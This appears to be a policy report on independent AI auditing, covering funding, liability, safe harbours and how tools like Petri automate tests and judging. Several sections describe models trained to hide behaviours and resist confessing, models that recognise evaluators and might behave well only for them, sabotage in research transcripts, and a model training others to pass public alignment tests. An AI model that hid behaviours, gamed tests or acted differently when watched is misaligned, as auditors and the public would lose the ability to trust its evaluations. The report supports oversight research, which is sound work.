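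AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judged a developer safe would have to pay claims, so it would have a reason to hire strict auditors. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion and there is a 1% chance of a disaster that does $50 billion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million, while society's is $500 million, so the insurer has reason to spend far less on prevention than the risk warrants. Insurers would also have to hire technical staff or existing evaluators, and hiring existing evaluators would not reduce their workload.

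### Paying, training and protecting newcomers

Money can come from a levy, a voluntary fund or a public grant. A levy of 0.1% on the American generative AI industry's 2024 revenue of about $25 billion would have raised $25 million. That would pay for 20 of the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues price at $1 million or more each, if the cost stayed close to that minimum. A compulsory levy also gives new firms reason to believe the work will still exist in three years. Under the opt-in fees that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, that confidence depends largely on what a developer would lose by opting out.

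Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a shared fund run by an independent manager. To qualify, assessors would need good internal security and a record of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. These conditions are sensible, but newcomers can't build a record without getting work. The fund could help them by reserving some grants for teams that pair a new organisation with an established one.

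Public grants suit work that no client will buy, such as building tests that every auditor can use. NTIA recommended that US federal agencies invest in personnel, technical infrastructure and tools for giving outsiders access to AI systems. In *Ecosystem Requirements*, NTIA also called for more investment in training students in applied statistics and related subjects. But legislators can cut a grant in any budget, and a student who begins a degree in 2027 won't be able to lead an audit for years.

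Retraining experienced people is faster. If 12 experienced evaluators each supervised two newcomers for a year, the field would gain 24 people, more than the 16 or so needed for quarterly reports on the six signatories of the White House Accord. Audits would slow down during that year. Frontier models need few enough auditors that a deliberate training effort could make a difference within about two years, if developers don't hire the graduates first.

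Independent researchers need legal protection more than training. A researcher who opens an ordinary account and gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has probably broken the developer's terms of use, even if the aim was to report the fault. The developer could close the account or threaten to sue. Software security has legal protections, established ways to report flaws, and bug bounties, which are payments for finding them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* says general-purpose AI doesn't yet have an equivalent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But that policy concerns security flaws, so a test of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women may fall outside it.

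A safe harbour would protect researchers who report what they find privately, avoid harming users and wait an agreed time before publishing. It would cost governments little and could bring in people whom no accreditation scheme would reach. Developers could reasonably worry that attackers would pose as researchers, so the protection should depend on how someone behaved and not on their stated purpose. A safe harbour wouldn't give researchers access to a developer's internal models or logs. Bug bounties are also limited, because they pay people who find a flaw but pay nothing for a careful test that finds none.

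NTIA suggests that independent evaluation may depend on making auditors liable for their work while shielding researchers from liability. The threat of a lawsuit gives auditors a reason to be careful, whatever the client wants. But liability also favours large accounting firms, which can survive a $50 million claim that would close a ten-person firm. A liability cap linked to the audit fee would keep small firms in the market, but it shouldn't apply to auditors who knowingly sign a false report.

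### Harms that nobody pays to check

New auditors will learn to examine what clients pay them to examine and what laws require. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

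The same risk exists in California. Under SB 813, the working groups that help set standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate", but the law doesn't guarantee them a place in the groups. Engineers and safety experts may well think of discrimination in hiring or a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but they are less likely to know how a rejected applicant or a distressed teenager encountered the system.

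Recruitment could make this imbalance worse. Frontier developers can pay $1 million for an audit of catastrophic risk, while people wrongly denied benefits by software can't commission an audit at all. If fees alone decide what new auditors do, many of the best will probably work on frontier models. The agency could counter this by giving affected groups seats in the working groups and by designating organisations for particular subjects, such as employment or health. Part of the income from a levy could be reserved for audits that affected people request, with the public body choosing the auditor.

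## How much of the auditing can AI systems do?

New auditors take a year or more to train, while AI systems can start work as soon as someone pays for the computing. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warned that audits took so much of researchers' time that people might not keep up without AI help. An audit team reads documents, writes tests, runs them, grades the results, investigates anomalies and reaches a verdict. AI systems do some of these tasks much better than others, so the time they save depends on the task.

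### How a Petri audit works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of the writing, running and grading of tests. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage safety research. The first version came with a trial of 111 scenarios on 14 models. The third has more than 170 built-in scenarios, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains how it runs them:

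1. A researcher writes a short instruction. In one built-in example, it describes a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't realise it, and the aim is to see whether the target (the model under test) will support reckless plans.
2. A second model, the auditor model, invents the user's details, writes the target's background instructions and starts the conversation. If the target tries to use a tool, such as a web search, the auditor model makes up the result.
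3. If the target resists, the auditor model can return to an earlier point and try another approach. By default it has up to 30 turns.
4. A third model, the judge model, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 measures and cites the messages behind each score.
5. People read the transcripts that look most worrying.

A full run typically takes a few hours. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios on each target with two auditor models, which produced 362 transcripts per target, and used three judge models to score each transcript. If a person needed 20 minutes to read and score a transcript, scoring all 362 once would take about three working weeks.

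People still have to decide what to look for. Anthropic says that when it creates new scenarios, it spends most of the time thinking up possible behaviours and situations. People also have to check the results. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that repeats of one scenario are hard to compare because the auditor model invents new surroundings in each run. The auditor model also sometimes gets stuck in a loop, and Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to drop or repeat such runs.

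### How often do judge models agree with people?

Agreement between AI judges and human raters varies widely with the judge model and the question. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with a person who rated 65 Petri transcripts for signs that the target model had detected that it was being tested. The average score from two recent models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the person's ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The older GPT-5.4, scoring every measure at once as Petri does by default, had a correlation of only 0.16.

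The 0.80 probably overstates how well the judge models perform. The person rating the transcripts saw the judge models' scores and explanations, though not which model had written them. At least one judge model had flagged each of the 65 transcripts, so the comparison can't show how many cases every judge model missed. Nobody checked the other measures, including the one for generally worrying behaviour, against human ratings.

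On a simpler question, GPT-5.4 agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework in which AI also writes the test scenarios, pairs of people labelled 160 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. The two people agreed on 80% of the records, and the model agreed with individual people 78% of the time. Even when both people gave the same label, the model disagreed in about 15% of cases. An evaluator has to check a judge model on the question it will grade, because good agreement on one question is weak evidence of good agreement on another.

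### Reading, investigating and reaching a verdict

AI agents already do much of the reading in large investigations, such as the one into the Hugging Face break-in. In one study, the best AI models matched or outperformed 25 human auditors at finding deliberate sabotage in research files, but both the models and the humans missed much of it (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*).

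Investigating an anomaly is harder to automate because the agent has to think of the right explanation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. On the hardest models, the success rate averaged about 22% across all the sets of tools.

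When the agent also received Petri transcripts, its success rate fell to 30.9%, partly because it followed Petri's leads instead of exploring for itself. In one case, the summaries directly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current agents would probably do better. However, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training.

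Verdicts are the least tested part of AI auditing. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) compared AI and human verdicts on solutions to mathematical problems. For solutions written as computer code, the AI verdict matched the human one 54% of the time, and 63% when the models worked through a structured review. For written proofs, the review did not improve agreement and made the models stricter, so they marked down more correct proofs. These were cheaper models, and stronger ones might do better. But a mathematical solution is at least right or wrong, whereas an auditor has to decide how much a worrying transcript matters. Anthropic notes that this depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. For biological or medical risks, a domain expert also has to judge how much harm could follow.

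### How many more audits could a team complete?

Suppose an audit takes a team 20 working days, the same four weeks as in the waiting-line example. The illustrative division below assumes that AI tools remove most of the time spent running tests but none of the time spent on negotiation, investigation or the verdict.

| Task | Days without AI tools | Days with AI tools | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
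| Negotiate access and set up | 4 | 4 | All of it |
| Read documents | 2 | 1 | Check the passages that matter most |
| Write tests | 3 | 2 | Choose what to look for |
| Run tests | 5 | 0.5 | Deal with failed runs |
| Grade results | 2 | 0.5 | Regrade a sample |
| Investigate anomalies | 2 | 2 | Direct the work and check the findings |
| Reach a verdict and write the report | 2 | 2 | All of it |
| Total | 20 | 12 | |

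With AI tools, a team that is never idle could complete nearly 22 audits a year instead of 13. If the tools sped up only the running of tests, it could complete about 17. Even if every task except negotiation and the verdict took no time, each audit would still take six days, so the team could complete at most 43 a year.

Waiting times would improve far more than output. When four teams received 49 requests a year, the mean wait was 18 weeks. If audits took 12 days, the same teams would be busy 57% of the time and the mean wait would be about two days. Modestly shorter audits could therefore relieve a severe overload, provided demand stayed the same.

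Most of the saving could also disappear. If automated tests produced so many doubtful results that the team spent seven days investigating them instead of two, an audit would take 17 days and the team would complete about 15 a year, only two more than without the tools. Negotiating access with the developer for ten days instead of four would have a similar effect, because testing tools can't speed up the developer's decision.

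### Who supplies the computing and the models?

Automation replaces some spending on salaries with spending on computing, and more trustworthy tests cost more to run. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's tests look more like real use. At each turn, the auditor model drafted four actions and revised each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the target. To compare this with simply running longer tests on a similar amount of computing, the researchers had to raise the usual limit of 30 turns to 235.

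The extra computing made the tests more realistic, but most were still recognisable. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared a test transcript with one from real use, it judged the test more realistic 2% of the time before the change and 7% after it. If it could not tell them apart, the figure would be about 50%. *Measuring eval awareness* argues that this measure is fragile. The ordinary tests with more turns were less realistic but produced more worrying behaviour, so an evaluator with a fixed budget must choose between realism and a wider search.

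The number of requests a model's provider allows may limit automated audits more than money does. Meridian Labs says the speed of a Petri run usually depends on this allowance. An evaluator who shares a capped connection before a launch would reach the cap sooner with automated tests than with manual ones. For some kinds of audit, extra queries also can't replace access to a model's internals, as the experiments on access and computing showed.

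Evaluators also often rely on tools from the companies they audit. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people across the industry would see Petri's results as neutral. But Petri still needs auditor and judge models, and the most capable ones belong to frontier developers. Ahlqvist and colleagues used an Anthropic model as the auditor in most experiments, received most of their computing from Anthropic and had an Anthropic employee as a senior author. They disclosed all of this, and few evaluators could do such work without similar support.

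A judge model may be lenient towards a model from the same company, or may share its blind spots. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed shared biases among Petri's limitations when the tool first appeared. Many researchers now average scores from several companies' models, but the average can hide a disagreement. One measure in the tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues was whether Claude Opus 4.8 put a user's wishes above its operator's instructions. Anthropic's Opus 5 never gave a score above 4 out of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 5 or more to 17 transcripts. Opus 5 may have favoured a related model, or the two judges may have read the scoring rules differently. Without human ratings, nobody can tell which judge was right, so an evaluator should have a person read the transcripts on which judge models disagree.

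Another weakness of open tools is that developers can train their models to pass them. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude, without human direction, trained other models to score better on public alignment tests. Such training may make a model safer, or it may only improve its behaviour in the situations the tests cover. Petri lets evaluators write their own scenarios, and keeping some of these private would help evaluators tell which has happened.

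### When a model recognises the tester

A model may also respond differently depending on who appears to be asking. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce and their collaborators gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, *User awareness in frontier models*). The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude received details such as an email address and a job description, as it often does in real use.

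The average effects were small. With the well-known AI figures, Claude reported being 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. Some individuals had larger effects. Claude was 7.3 points less likely than average to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when they seemed to come from the linguist Emily Bender. Two evaluators could therefore run the same test under their own names and get different results.

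Other models do this too. Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, and 22 reported less confidence in their own behaviour with Askell than with ordinary users. A model's reasoning seldom reveals the effect. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30% of its reasoning records and the newest Claude and GPT models in less than 3%, though Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%.

Evaluators can easily remove their names and email addresses from the accounts they use, but that won't help if a model identifies them from their writing style or files. Tests with invented users may also miss behaviour that appears only with real, prominent people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't let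 auditors anticipate new problems. Both methods seem necessary, since samples show what a model is already doing and tests can create situations that have not yet come up. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the narrow set of tasks they tried, but a model that can recognise evaluators could in principle behave well only for them.

### Do human auditors do any better?

Human auditors share some of AI auditors' weaknesses. The people who labelled agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe disagreed with each other in a fifth of cases, about as often as the AI disagreed with them. People also miss sabotage, get tired near a deadline and may want to work for the developer later. A model can recognise a human tester at least as easily as an automated one, because an automated tester can take on a new invented identity for every conversation.

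Mistakes by AI tools can spread further than human ones, though. Two human teams with different training will probably overlook different things, but if every evaluator uses the same judge model, a kind of deception that it misses could pass every audit. Human regrading offers some protection if it includes transcripts that the judge model passed. In a run of 362 transcripts, a random tenth would take about 12 hours to read at 20 minutes each, or half a day for a team of three. If the judge model had missed a problem in 5% of the transcripts, that sample would have about an 84% chance of including at least one of those transcripts, but the team would still have to recognise the problem.
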